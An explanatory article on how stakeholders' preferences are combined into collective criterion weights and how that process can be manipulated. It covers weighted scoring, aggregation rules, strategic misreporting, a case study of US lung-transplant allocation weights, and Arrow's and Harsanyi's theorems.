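# Turning stakeholders' preferences into collective weights, and how the process can be manipulated

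## What does it mean to set collective weights?

Public bodies often choose between options by scoring them. Officials list the criteria that matter to the decision, rate each option on every criterion, multiply each rating by a weight that sets how much the criterion counts, and add up the results. When stakeholders, the people with an interest in the decision, disagree about what matters most, somebody has to combine their views into a single set of weights. This problem belongs partly to social choice theory, which studies rules for combining individual inputs into a collective result, and partly to mechanism design, which studies how such rules perform when people answer strategically to influence the outcome. It also involves political economy, because whoever picks the rule has their own interests.

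Groups set collective weights in very different settings. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) describes a town council that asks residents how to split its annual funding between new facilities, clean streets and public safety. Each answer is a list of shares that add up to 1, so the council is in effect asking for weights. International organisations rank countries with composite indices, which add up weighted indicators of, say, competitiveness or sustainability. Planners use multi-criteria decision analysis to compare road routes or environmental policies, and some transplant systems rank patients for donated organs by a weighted score. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes how developers face the problem when training AI models, because the people who judge a model's answers disagree and the model has to be helpful, harmless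 and honest at once.

### The weighted score

With m criteria, the score of an option x is

score(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wm·xm

where x1 is the option's rating on the first criterion, w1 is the weight on that criterion, and so on. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the whole list (w1, ..., wm) is a weight vector. This is the standard form in the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, where ratings typically run from 0 to 100. The formula assumes that the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on how the option does on a third. Facilitators can spot a breach of that assumption when a stakeholder refuses to compare two criteria and says "it depends".

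A small change in the weights can change the decision. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) contains an invented example with four options, of which two are serious contenders:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Score, original weights | Score, revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 | 82.5 |
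| Option C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 | 83 |
| Original weights | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | | |
| Revised weights | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | |

Option A wins under the original weights and option C under the revised ones. A smaller revision, moving 0.07 of weight from criterion 4 to criterion 2 and leaving the rest unchanged, is enough to put C ahead by 83.4 to 83.25. Anyone who cares which option wins therefore has a reason to care about changes of a few hundredths in the weights.

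### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how many units of one criterion make up for one unit of the other. Suppose an option loses one unit on criterion j, so that its score falls by wj. To restore the score, its rating on another criterion r has to rise by some amount S, which adds wr·S. The loss and the gain cancel when S = wj/wr, and this amount stays the same however well or badly the option already does on either criterion. The natural reading of a weight of 0.5, "this criterion is half of what matters", is therefore wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

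Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive this result and point out that the weights therefore depend on the units. Their example is a sustainability index in which 100 million euros of extra GDP make up for the loss of one percentage point of protected species. With GDP in euros, the weight on species has to be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If the statistician switches to GDP per head in a country of a million people, the same trade-off is one point for 100 euros a head, and the ratio of the weights drops to 100. Putting everything on a common scale first doesn't solve the problem. In their table of three countries, dividing each country's figure by the leader's turns the 100 million euros into 0.001, but the 100 euros a head into about 0.003.

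So a weighted sum can't properly use the answer to a question like "how important is safety to you, out of 100?" The British guidance gives the example of someone buying a family car. Safety matters enormously to the buyer, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it does little to separate them. The guidance's remedy is swing weighting, in which stakeholders consider the swing from the worst to the best level on each criterion, give 100 to the swing that matters most, and rate the others against it. Dividing each rating by the total gives the weights. For instance, ratings of 50, 100, 20 and 30 produce the original weights in the table above.

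According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), most composite indices give every indicator the same weight, which is still a value judgement and can hide the lack of any better basis. Other index builders ask experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, giving more to those they consider important, a method that works for at most 10 to 12 indicators. Munda and Nardo consider it plainly inconsistent to use weights that express importance in a weighted sum, where they act as exchange rates between indicators. They argue that weights can mean importance only under a rule that doesn't let a strong score on one criterion compensate for a weak score on another. In their view, those who keep the weighted sum should ask people directly for their trade-offs, though they concede that this is much harder and fails when the ratings themselves are uncertain.

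The argument seems right, though the fault it exposes lies mainly in how officials question people, and a weighted sum built on properly stated trade-offs avoids it. It still causes a problem for collective weights. Two stakeholders who both write down 0.5 agree only if they had the same scale in mind, with the same end points. And an official who stretches a scale after stakeholders have reported their weights, so that each unit of performance earns fewer points, lowers the real weight of that criterion without changing any reported weight.

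### From individual reports to a collective vector

Suppose, then, that everyone has agreed on the scales of three criteria, and that three stakeholders report the weights they want:

- Stakeholder 1: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)
- Stakeholder 2: (0.3, 0.5, 0.2)
- Stakeholder 3: (0.2, 0.2, 0.6)

A profile is the full set of reports. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns one collective weight vector to every possible profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* stresses that a rule is only the mapping from inputs to outputs, so two committees with different instructions use the same rule if they would reach the same result for every profile.

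The simplest rule is to average the stakeholders' weights. Here the three weights for each criterion add up to 1, so every average is one third. No stakeholder asked for this result, and it looks like the equal weighting an index builder might choose for lack of information, even though every stakeholder had a definite view.

The average also contains a decision about people. In its general form, which Kułakowski and Szybowski (2024), in *My part is bigger than yours*, set out for panels of experts, each stakeholder i has an influence weight pi, the influence weights add up to 1, and the collective weight on criterion j is

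Wj = p1·w1j + p2·w2j + ... + pn·wnj

where wij is the weight that stakeholder i puts on criterion j. Weights on criteria set urgency against cost, say, while influence weights set one person's opinion against another's. The two multiply. If a stakeholder with an influence weight of 0.25 raises their weight on a criterion by 0.1, the collective weight rises by 0.025. Equivalently, an option's collective score is the average of the scores that the stakeholders would each have given it with their own weights, with every stakeholder counting in proportion to pi.

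In the example, equal influence gives each criterion a weight of one third. If stakeholder 3 counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the same reports give (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Other rules change the result without changing anyone's influence. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives weights from people's comparisons of criteria two at a time. For AHP, *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (2023) prefers the geometric mean, which multiplies the reports and takes a root. Elkind and colleagues also examine the median of the reports on each criterion. The results of either rule have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

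| Rule applied to the same three reports | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal influence | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average, stakeholder 3 counts for half | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Median on each criterion, rescaled | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Criterion 3 gets anything from a quarter to two fifths of the weight, and all three stakeholders have said the same thing throughout.

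Unequal influence weights violate anonymity, the social choice condition that the result must stay the same when people swap their reports. That is not always a reason to reject them. Kułakowski and Szybowski consider coauthors who have to divide a prize for a joint paper, and argue that those who did more of the work know more about who did what. They therefore set each coauthor's influence equal to that person's final share. Since influence and shares then depend on each other, the method starts with equal influence, averages the reports, uses the resulting shares as the new influence weights, and repeats. The process settles on a single answer as long as every reported share is positive.

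Influence weights can also exist without anyone writing them down. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to appoint some stakeholders as "decision stakeholders", whose preferences enter the model. The others offer context and expertise and may sway the decision stakeholders, but their influence weight in the formula is zero. A statistical method can have a similar effect. *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (2023) works through a case with five decision-makers and four criteria. Four of the five give the last criterion a weight between 0.039 and 0.053, and the fifth gives it 0.218. The plain average is 0.081, which is higher than four of the five wanted. An alternative procedure in the same paper gives one of the five decision-makers an influence weight of nearly zero. That may be a sensible way to treat an outlier, but it is also a decision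 that one person's view should hardly count, and readers would not see that decision in the final weights.

### Distance, misreports and strategyproof rules

To say whether a stakeholder gains or loses from a change in the collective weights, theorists need a measure of how far a result lies from what the person wanted. Much of the recent work on dividing budgets uses the l1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all criteria:

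d(p, q) = |p1 − q1| + |p2 − q2| + ... + |pm − qm|

The distance runs from 0, for identical vectors, to 2, for vectors with no overlap. In the example, the equal average is 1/3 from stakeholders 1 and 2, and 8/15 from stakeholder 3. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent measure that is easier to picture, the share of the budget that goes where the stakeholder wanted it, which equals 1 minus half the distance. This share is about 83% for stakeholders 1 and 2, and about 73% for stakeholder 3.

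A misreport is a report that differs from what the stakeholder truly wants, made in order to change the result. A rule is strategyproof if no stakeholder can ever gain by misreporting alone. That is, for any profile, any stakeholder i with true ideal pi, and any other vector that i might report, the result under the misreport must be at least as far from pi as the result under the honest report. This condition is demanding, because a rule violates it if even one person can gain by misreporting in a single profile. Some papers use "truthful" or "incentive compatible" instead of "strategyproof".

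It also depends on the assumption about what people want. The l1 distance treats a shift of 0.1 as equally bad on every criterion, which will not suit a stakeholder who cares about only one. The distance also compares weight vectors, while many stakeholders care about the final decision. In the British example, moving 0.07 from criterion 4 to criterion 2 changes the winner, while moving 0.07 the other way increases option A's lead, yet both are shifts of 0.14 in l1 distance. A lobby for option C might accept weights further from its honest view of the criteria if they put C first, and a proof that rests on l1 distance does not rule out misreporting to get them.

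### Four ways to steer the result

Someone who wants different collective weights can try to influence the stakeholders' reported preferences, the procedure, the people who decide, or the rules that bind those people.

Any stakeholder can misreport their preferences, and doing so is easy to exploit when the collective weights are the average of the reports. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) describes a voter who wants a 60% to 40% split between two projects but reports 100% to 0%, to pull the average towards the first project when it has little support. A strategyproof rule prevents anyone acting alone from gaining by misreporting, but it doesn't prevent the other three kinds of manipulation.

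Whoever controls the procedure controls the list of criteria, their scales, the questions and the choice of aggregation rule. Perhaps the simplest way to manipulate the weights is to split a criterion. If someone replaces one of three equally weighted criteria with two indicators that measure nearly the same thing, and then weights all four equally, that concern's share of the weight rises from a third to a half. The OECD calls this double counting, and it can be hard to distinguish from an honest attempt to add detail. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, and one could defend either keeping both at full weight or reducing their weights. The European Commission's *Tools for Composite Indicators Building* warns that carelessly built indicators can end up "misinterpreted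 or manipulated", and an outsider would struggle to tell which had happened in a case like this.

The people who decide are a target for interest groups because they choose the decision stakeholders and the influence weights, and often have the last word on the weights themselves. The Government Analysis Function says it is often appropriate to leave weighting to people with a strategic view of the whole problem. There are decent reasons for this, but it also gives an interest group fewer people to win over. Lobbying here means spending money, effort or information to influence those who set the weights, and it may affect a single decision. Capture is a lasting state in which the decision-making body serves an interest group instead of those it was set up to serve.

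Rules can also limit what the deciders may do. *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's manual for appraising public spending, lets officials use multi-criteria decision analysis, with swing weighting, to narrow a long list of options. It recommends against the similarly named multi-criteria analysis, by which it means simple "weighting and scoring" that lacks an objective basis and can reduce transparency. This guidance is fairly mild. A constitutional constraint is stronger, because it limits the weights, or how officials set them, and is harder to change than the weights themselves. An example would be a minimum weight for one criterion, fixed in law. Such limits are worth fighting over because they narrow what the other three routes can achieve. A group that persuades a legislature to set a minimum weight for its favourite criterion keeps that minimum through every later round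 of weighting.

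## What happened when US transplant officials asked stakeholders for weights?

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules that determine which patient gets the first offer of a donated organ. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees OPTN, and the non-profit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) ran its daily operations for decades. The old rules for lungs sorted patients into classes, such as those inside and outside a circle around the donor's hospital. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) describes OPTN's plan to replace these hard boundaries with a single weighted score, which OPTN calls continuous distribution.

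OPTN's lung committee, made up of transplant professionals and patients, settled on six criteria. Medical urgency is based on how soon a patient is likely to die without a transplant, and post-transplant survival on how long the patient is likely to live with one. Candidate biology gives points to patients whose blood type, height or antibodies make a match hard to find. Two more criteria give priority to patients under 18 and to those who have donated an organ themselves. The last, placement efficiency, mostly gives priority to patients close to the donor's hospital. To find out how much each criterion should count, OPTN invited anyone with an interest in transplantation to take part in an online exercise that used AHP.

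### How AHP turns comparisons into weights

In AHP, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, participants compare criteria two at a time instead of assigning weights directly. For each pair, they choose the criterion that should count more and rate the difference from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme difference). The six criteria made 15 pairs, and OPTN added a 16th question about two parts of placement efficiency.

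The answers go into a comparison matrix. The entry in row i and column j says how many times as important criterion i is as criterion j, and the mirror entry is its reciprocal. Suppose a participant considers urgency 2 times as important as survival and 6 times as important as efficiency, and survival 5 times as important as efficiency:

| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
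|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.58 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| Efficiency | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

These answers don't quite fit together. If urgency is twice survival and survival is five times efficiency, urgency should be ten times efficiency, and the participant said six. The weights therefore have to be a compromise. Saaty's method looks for the weight vector w that solves

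A·w = λ·w

where A is the matrix and λ its largest eigenvalue. A simpler method takes the geometric mean of each row and divides it by the total for all rows. With three criteria the two methods give the same weights, and with more they usually differ little. For perfectly consistent answers λ equals the number of criteria, n, and contradictions push it higher. Saaty's consistency index, (λ − n)/(n − 1), measures the excess. He compared it with the average for random answers and advised people to reconsider when the ratio exceeded 0.1. Here λ is 3.03 and the ratio is below 0.03, so the participant could leave the answers as they are.

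The usual way to combine several people's answers is to take the geometric mean for each comparison and derive the weights from the combined matrix. Suppose one person rates urgency 4 times as important as survival, and another rates survival 4 times as important as urgency. The plain average of 4 and 1/4 is 2.125 in either direction, so each criterion would be about twice as important as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in either direction, which is coherent, but two people who considered the criteria equally important would give the same result. Alcorn reports that answers varied widely within each group of participants, and that many combined comparisons came out moderate or equal as a result.

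AHP also cannot record the view that a criterion should not count at all. A participant who treats five criteria as equal and gives each a 9 against the sixth still leaves the sixth with 1/46 of the weight, about 2%. If the participant answers 3, a moderate preference, the sixth criterion gets 1/16, about 6%.

### Who answered

Between August and early October 2020, 196 people responded. Those who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average, about half a minute per question. According to the minutes of the lung committee's meeting on 15 October (OPTN, 2020), 44% of participants were transplant hospital professionals, 31% were patients, 9% were staff of organ procurement organisations (the regional bodies that recover organs and offer them to hospitals), 7% were other medical or research professionals, 5% were members of the general public, and 4% were staff of tissue-matching laboratories.

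Alcorn warned the committee that the pooled result leaned towards the hospital professionals because there were more of them, and published a second result with the influence weights changed so that the six groups counted equally. This reduced the hospital professionals' share from 44% to 17%, but it also reduced the patients' share from 31% to 17% and made each laboratory worker count 11 times as much as each hospital professional. The four professional groups together had 64% of the influence in the pooled result and 67% in the second, so the change did not reduce the influence of professionals as a whole.

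The patients were also an unusual sample. The minutes count 57 of them. Two thirds were transplant recipients or their relatives, and only 17%, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member from that region had encouraged several patients to take part. UNOS staff saw no geographic pattern in the answers, though most groups were too small to break down by place. When asked about a wider second round, they replied that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample. Alcorn told the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey, and that it should read the participants' comments alongside the numbers. One person who commented on the plan complained that the process included professionals, patients on committees and some educated participants, but not the true population of sick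 patients.

### Three sets of weights

OPTN also wanted to know what weights the old rules implied. The research firm RTI International estimated them from records of past allocation decisions. Alcorn compares these estimates with the lung committee's own AHP answers and with the community's, counting the six groups equally:

| Criterion | Old policy, estimated | Lung committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
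| Medical urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Post-transplant survival (one year) | 3% | 10% | 19% |
| Patient under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Candidate biology | 5% | 19% | 18% |
| Prior living donor | – | 9% | 11% |
| Proximity or placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |

Alcorn lists the committee's weight on biology as 10%, which makes the committee's weights add up to only 91%. The figure is almost certainly a misprint for 19%, because Alcorn reports in the same article that the three equity criteria (biology, age and prior donation) received a combined 54% of the committee's weight. The community's weights add up to 98%, presumably because of rounding.

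The old policy's 81% weight for proximity depends on the range of distances used to calculate it, so it doesn't prove that the policy gave little weight to anything else. Alcorn explains that the figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, further than anyone might consider sending a lung. Over less extreme distances, proximity still had the largest weight, but it was far below 81%. If every mile counted the same, for example, measuring the old policy over 1,000 nautical miles would reduce proximity's weight to about 49% without changing who gets a lung.

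Exchange rates, the trade-offs that the weights imply, give a fairer comparison. The minutes of the committee's meeting on 21 October, also from OPTN (2020), list how many nautical miles closer to the donor a patient would have to be to make up for one day of expected survival:

| | Old policy | Lung committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
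| One day more with a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

Under the old policy, a patient with 100 days to live went ahead of one with 99 if the first was just over a mile closer. The committee's and the community's figures apply only to distances long enough to require a flight, so the comparison is rough. But both groups wanted a day of life to outweigh more than 20 times as many miles as it did under the old policy, and this finding doesn't depend on the 4,415-mile figure.

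The exchange rates also disturbed some of the people who had produced them. One committee member called them unsettling and said that the answers would have been different if the questions had included numbers. Both sets of weights would have put a child anywhere in the country ahead of an otherwise equal adult at the donor's own hospital, which nobody could easily foresee while comparing criteria in pairs. UNOS staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between more detailed scenarios, but thought it would work less well with patients. AHP was hard on some patients too, and a member reported that they had felt as if they were playing God.

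### Urgency against survival

The sharpest disagreement was over how much priority to give the sickest patients. The old lung score, which ranked patients within the classes, gave two thirds of its weight to urgency and one third to survival after the transplant. Every group in the community exercise wanted more weight on survival than that. Hospital professionals stayed closest to the old balance, with 56% for urgency and 44% for survival, while the general public nearly reversed it, with 36% and 64%. The committee instead raised urgency's share to about 75% and cut survival's to about 25%.

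In the old score, one less day of life on the waiting list counted as much as two more days after a transplant. It counted as much as 2.8 days under the committee's weights and 0.9 days under the community's. If the rate were one for one, the score would measure the extra days of life, within a year, that a patient gains from the transplant.

Much of the dispute probably arose because the exercise defined survival as living for one year after the transplant, while many participants wrote comments about the longer term. The committee's chair pointed out that nearly all recipients live a year, so one-year survival barely distinguishes candidates. The car buyer in the British guidance has the same problem, since safety matters enormously but deserves a low weight when the cars differ little in safety. Committee members who had answered the question as written said they would have answered differently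 about long-term survival. In an informal poll after the discussion, nine members still favoured urgency, three favoured survival and two rated them equal.

### The weights that took effect

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023 (Kwon, Caboti-Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score*). OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the score's weights before a change in 2026: 25% for waiting-list survival (the urgency criterion), 25% for post-transplant survival, 20% for patients under 18, 15% for biology, 10% for placement efficiency and 5% for prior living donors. The new score measured post-transplant survival over five years instead of one.

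These weights differ from both groups' answers, with an l1 distance of about 0.24 from the community's and 0.32 from the committee's. Survival, whose definition had changed, accounts for nearly half of the gap to the committee's answers but only a quarter of the gap to the community's. UNOS staff had told the committee from the start that the AHP results would not bind it. Under OPTN's procedure, a committee drafts a policy, the public comments, and the Board of Directors decides.

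Early results are good. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), reports that national and multicentre analyses found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the new system. *Lung transplant waitlist deaths drop under new composite allocation system* (Danford, 2025) summarises a study by Mary Raddawi and colleagues at Columbia University, who used records of 24,368 patients listed since 2015. After the change, a smaller share of patients died or dropped off the list, including among the most urgent cases. But OPTN abolished the old boundaries and introduced the new weights at the same time. A before-and-after comparison can therefore suggest that the whole package worked, but it provides very little evidence about whether 25% was a better weight for urgency than 18% or 27%.

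The weights lasted about three years. HRSA found that procurement organisations were increasingly placing lungs out of sequence by skipping patients at the top of the list, and it linked the rise to the new policy. In October 2025 the Board asked the lung committee for changes. According to the minutes from OPTN (2025), 12 members voted on 17 November to keep the efficiency weight unchanged and monitor the trend, since out-of-sequence placement was already falling. The committee also had to choose a fallback. Nine members picked a version that raised the weight to 15% and gave fewer points to distant hospitals, and three abstained. In simulations, this version shortened the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles. It also slightly raised deaths on the waiting list, though within the margin of error, and slightly lowered transplant rates for children and the shortest candidates.

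Three days later the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15% as an emergency measure, according to its minutes (OPTN 2025). It cut all the other weights proportionally, so urgency and survival each fell from 25% to 23.6%. In May 2026 HRSA (2026) announced that the change was in effect and that the public could comment until 3 July. The measure lapses after 12 months unless the Board makes it permanent. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group that campaigned against the change, said that nearly 350 people had used its website to comment. LifeLink of Georgia, a procurement organisation whose own work the change should simplify, asked the Board to explain why it had departed from its expert committee's advice.

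The Board had a real problem to solve and the authority to make the final decision. But it chose a 50% increase in the weight of the criterion that the community had ranked last in 2020, and the public had no chance to comment beforehand.

The same concern about skipped patients halted the extension of continuous distribution to other organs. In July 2025, HRSA announced in *Modernization in Action* (2025) that OPTN would pause all new policy work on it, including for hearts and kidneys. The heart committee had already run its own exercise in early 2024, in which 702 participants gave 37.4% of the weight to urgency, 23.7% to children, 14.1% to prior living donors and only 3.2% to proximity (OPTN, *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, 2024). In its August 2026 update, HRSA (2026) announced neither a restart for other organs nor a final vote on the lung weights.

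### Did OPTN ask the right people the right question?

In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) argue that OPTN's exercises treat answers as sincere ethical views although many participants have something to gain. Hospitals want to perform more transplants. Small rural centres gain when organs travel further and urban centres gain when they stay close, so their staff have reason to report different weights on distance. Patients have reason to favour criteria that would move them up the list. Incentives can also affect which criteria are chosen, since a hospital will prefer whichever survival period, one year or five, makes its record look better. They also cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a general result on how voting rules can be manipulated.

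This argument is about incentives and includes no evidence that anyone misreported in OPTN's exercises. The staff found no geographic pattern in 2020, but this counts only slightly against the argument because the groups were small. One person could not have changed the results much alone. Each participant had about half a percent of the influence in the pooled result, and each of the eight or so laboratory workers had about 2% in the equal-groups version. The more plausible risk is that people with a shared interest lean the same way without coordinating, and nobody could distinguish that from a shared ethical view.

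Their second example is a heart survey that gave prior living donors a weight of 13.9%. They argue that if the pool of patients is fixed, this weight should apparently be zero, because having donated a kidney years ago doesn't make anyone need a heart more urgently. They acknowledge that a positive weight could encourage more people to become living donors. The lung committee debated the same issue in 2020. One member thought priority for past donors was morally fair, while another asked why donating an organ should count for more than adopting a child. In the poll, 10 of 15 members wanted to drop the criterion, but it still got a weight of 5%. AHP may account for some of the criterion's weight in the surveys, because participants who wanted to give it zero couldn't enter that.

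The most important part of the critique by Anagnostides and colleagues is that people should be asked about ends, the outcomes they want, and computers should find the weights that best produce them. Urgency and survival are a good example. Someone who wants to maximise extra days of life within a year has already decided to trade the two one for one, so asking them to rate the two criteria from 1 to 9 can only add noise. One participant in 2020 made nearly the same point, objecting that the question shouldn't be either-or because what mattered was the difference between survival with and without a transplant. Placement efficiency is also a means to other ends. Few people value short flights for their own sake, and the Board raised the weight in 2025 to make procurement organisations follow the list.

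Asking about ends would remove some confusion, but people would still have to weigh the ends against each other, for example by deciding how many life-years it is worth giving up to favour children or those who will die soonest. Hospitals and patients have the same stakes in that decision. The computation also requires reliable predictions. During the 2025 debate, a representative of the registry that analyses US transplant data warned that the limited simulations made the full effect of a five-point change hard to predict.

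There is also a case for letting people with a stake in the outcome speak. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge it in a different context, the use of heart pumps. After a 2018 rule gave higher priority to patients on a certain balloon pump, the share of patients who had one before their transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. A clinician might reply that some of this increase reflected sound judgement, because the rule was crude and some patients were sicker than their official status implied.

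The reply also applies reasonably well to surveys. Procurement staff gave placement efficiency more weight than any other group did, and they also know best how an allocation goes wrong. One lung committee member explained that distance mattered because a transplant team from the member's own centre had died in a plane crash. UNOS staff had a point when they preferred informed participants to a large sample. But the people who know most about distance tend to work for the organisations that gain or lose by it, and nobody can tell from a number between 1 and 9 whether it reflects their knowledge or their organisation's interests.

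## What does social choice theory rule out, and what does it leave possible?

OPTN used AHP to combine its participants' answers, but it could have used many other rules. Social choice theorists compare rules by listing properties a good rule should have and proving which rules, if any, have them all. When people report only rankings, no rule can have all the properties on certain short, reasonable-looking lists. When people report numbers such as weights, rules can combine more of these properties, but somebody has to decide how one person's numbers compare with another's, which amounts to setting influence weights.

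### Arrow's theorem

Suppose OPTN had asked people only to rank three of its criteria, and three people had answered:

- Person 1: urgency, survival, age
- Person 2: survival, age, urgency
- Person 3: age, urgency, survival

Two of the three rank urgency above survival, two rank survival above age, and two rank age above urgency. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. A committee that voted on one pair at a time could rank any of the three criteria first, depending on the order of the votes.

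In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. His answer involves five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too.
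- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

With more than two alternatives, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails only the social ordering condition. The Borda count, which awards points by position, always produces a ranking but fails independence. In the Encyclopedia's example, three voters rank four candidates, and B leads A by 11 points to 10. If one voter then moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

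Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions has a dictator. The simplest of the proofs has four steps:

1. Suppose every voter ranks option b either first or last. Then b must also come first or last collectively. If it came in between, with a at or above b and b at or above c, every voter could move c above a without changing any comparison with b, because b is at one end of every ballot. By independence, a would stay at or above b, and b at or above c, so a would be at or above c. But everyone now ranks c above a, so by the Pareto condition c must come out ahead, which is a contradiction.
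2. Start with b last on every ballot, and therefore last collectively. Move b to the top of one ballot after another. When some voter, V, makes the move, b's collective position changes, and by step 1 it jumps straight from last to first.
3. Now let V rank a above b and b above c. The voters who moved before V keep b first, the others keep it last, and all of them order a and c as they like. Each voter orders a and b as they did just before V's move, when b was last collectively, so a beats b. Each voter orders b and c as they did just after the move, so b beats c. Then a beats c, even if V is the only person who wants that.
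4. Repeating the argument with c in b's place produces a voter who dictates the order of a and b. V's move changed that order in step 2, so this voter can only be V.

The proof depends on independence, but independence is the condition with the weakest justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surprisingly little has been published in its defence. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, it would require that the collective ranking of Bush and Gore not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot. The best argument for independence is that rules that violate it tend to reward strategic voting, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that nearly every way of picking a winner from rankings has that problem.

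Another way to avoid the impossibility results is to require the rule to handle only some preference profiles. Majority cycles can't occur when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one ideal point on a shared line and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. But weight vectors lie on a line only when there are two criteria.

### What numbers add

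Arrow allowed only rankings because, as he put it, "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". A utility is a number that measures how good an option is for a person. Stakeholders' weights provide more than a ranking because they also imply how large the gap between two options is. Whether this extra information helps depends on how a rule is allowed to use it.

The economist Amartya Sen worked this out in 1970 by asking which changes to people's numbers leave the real information untouched. If two sets of numbers contain the same information, the rule must give the same collective ranking for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible assumptions, with very different consequences:

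| What the numbers mean | Changes that must not affect the result | Example of a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Only each person's own ranking | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | None |
| Also the size of each person's own gains and losses | Multiplying and shifting each person's numbers separately | None |
| Gains and losses are comparable between people | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same factor, shifting each person's separately | Add up the utilities |
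| Levels are comparable between people | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Maximin: maximise the utility of the worst-off person |

The second row matters most for weighted scores. Even if every stakeholder can state exactly how much better one option is than another, Arrow's result still holds unless the rule can also compare those amounts between people. If both gains and levels are comparable, many rules are possible, and theorists need further conditions to choose between summing and maximin.

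Grading is a related way to avoid Arrow's impossibility. If people grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible", ranking the options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades instead of rankings. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that grading changes the problem. But this approach works only if everyone means the same thing by each grade. If people have different thresholds for the grades, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a similar impossibility applies.

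Researchers have also applied Arrow's theorem to criteria instead of people. If urgency, survival and distance each only ranked the patients, no rule could combine those rankings into an overall one while meeting Arrow's conditions. A weighted score avoids this problem because its exchange rates make the criteria comparable. The philosopher Susan Hurley questioned whether the theorem applies to moral criteria, since a criterion's ranking of the same options is fixed, unlike a voter's, so a rule for criteria need not handle every possible combination of rankings. That seems a fair point about a single decision, but a scoring formula has to handle the many combinations that arise across thousands of different patients.

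### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It concerns lotteries, that is, options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three premises:

- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each individual obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so that one can assign utilities to outcomes and rank lotteries by their average utility.
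- The collective ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good collectively, and if it is also better for someone, it is better collectively.

It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities represents the collective ranking:

U(x) = b1·u1(x) + b2·u2(x) + ... + bn·un(x)

The proof first uses the third premise to show that collective utility depends only on the individual utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their utilities for those outcomes. By the second premise, the collective utility of the coin toss must likewise be the average of the two outcomes' collective utilities. The same holds for other probabilities, with weighted averages. Collective utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect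 the ranking.

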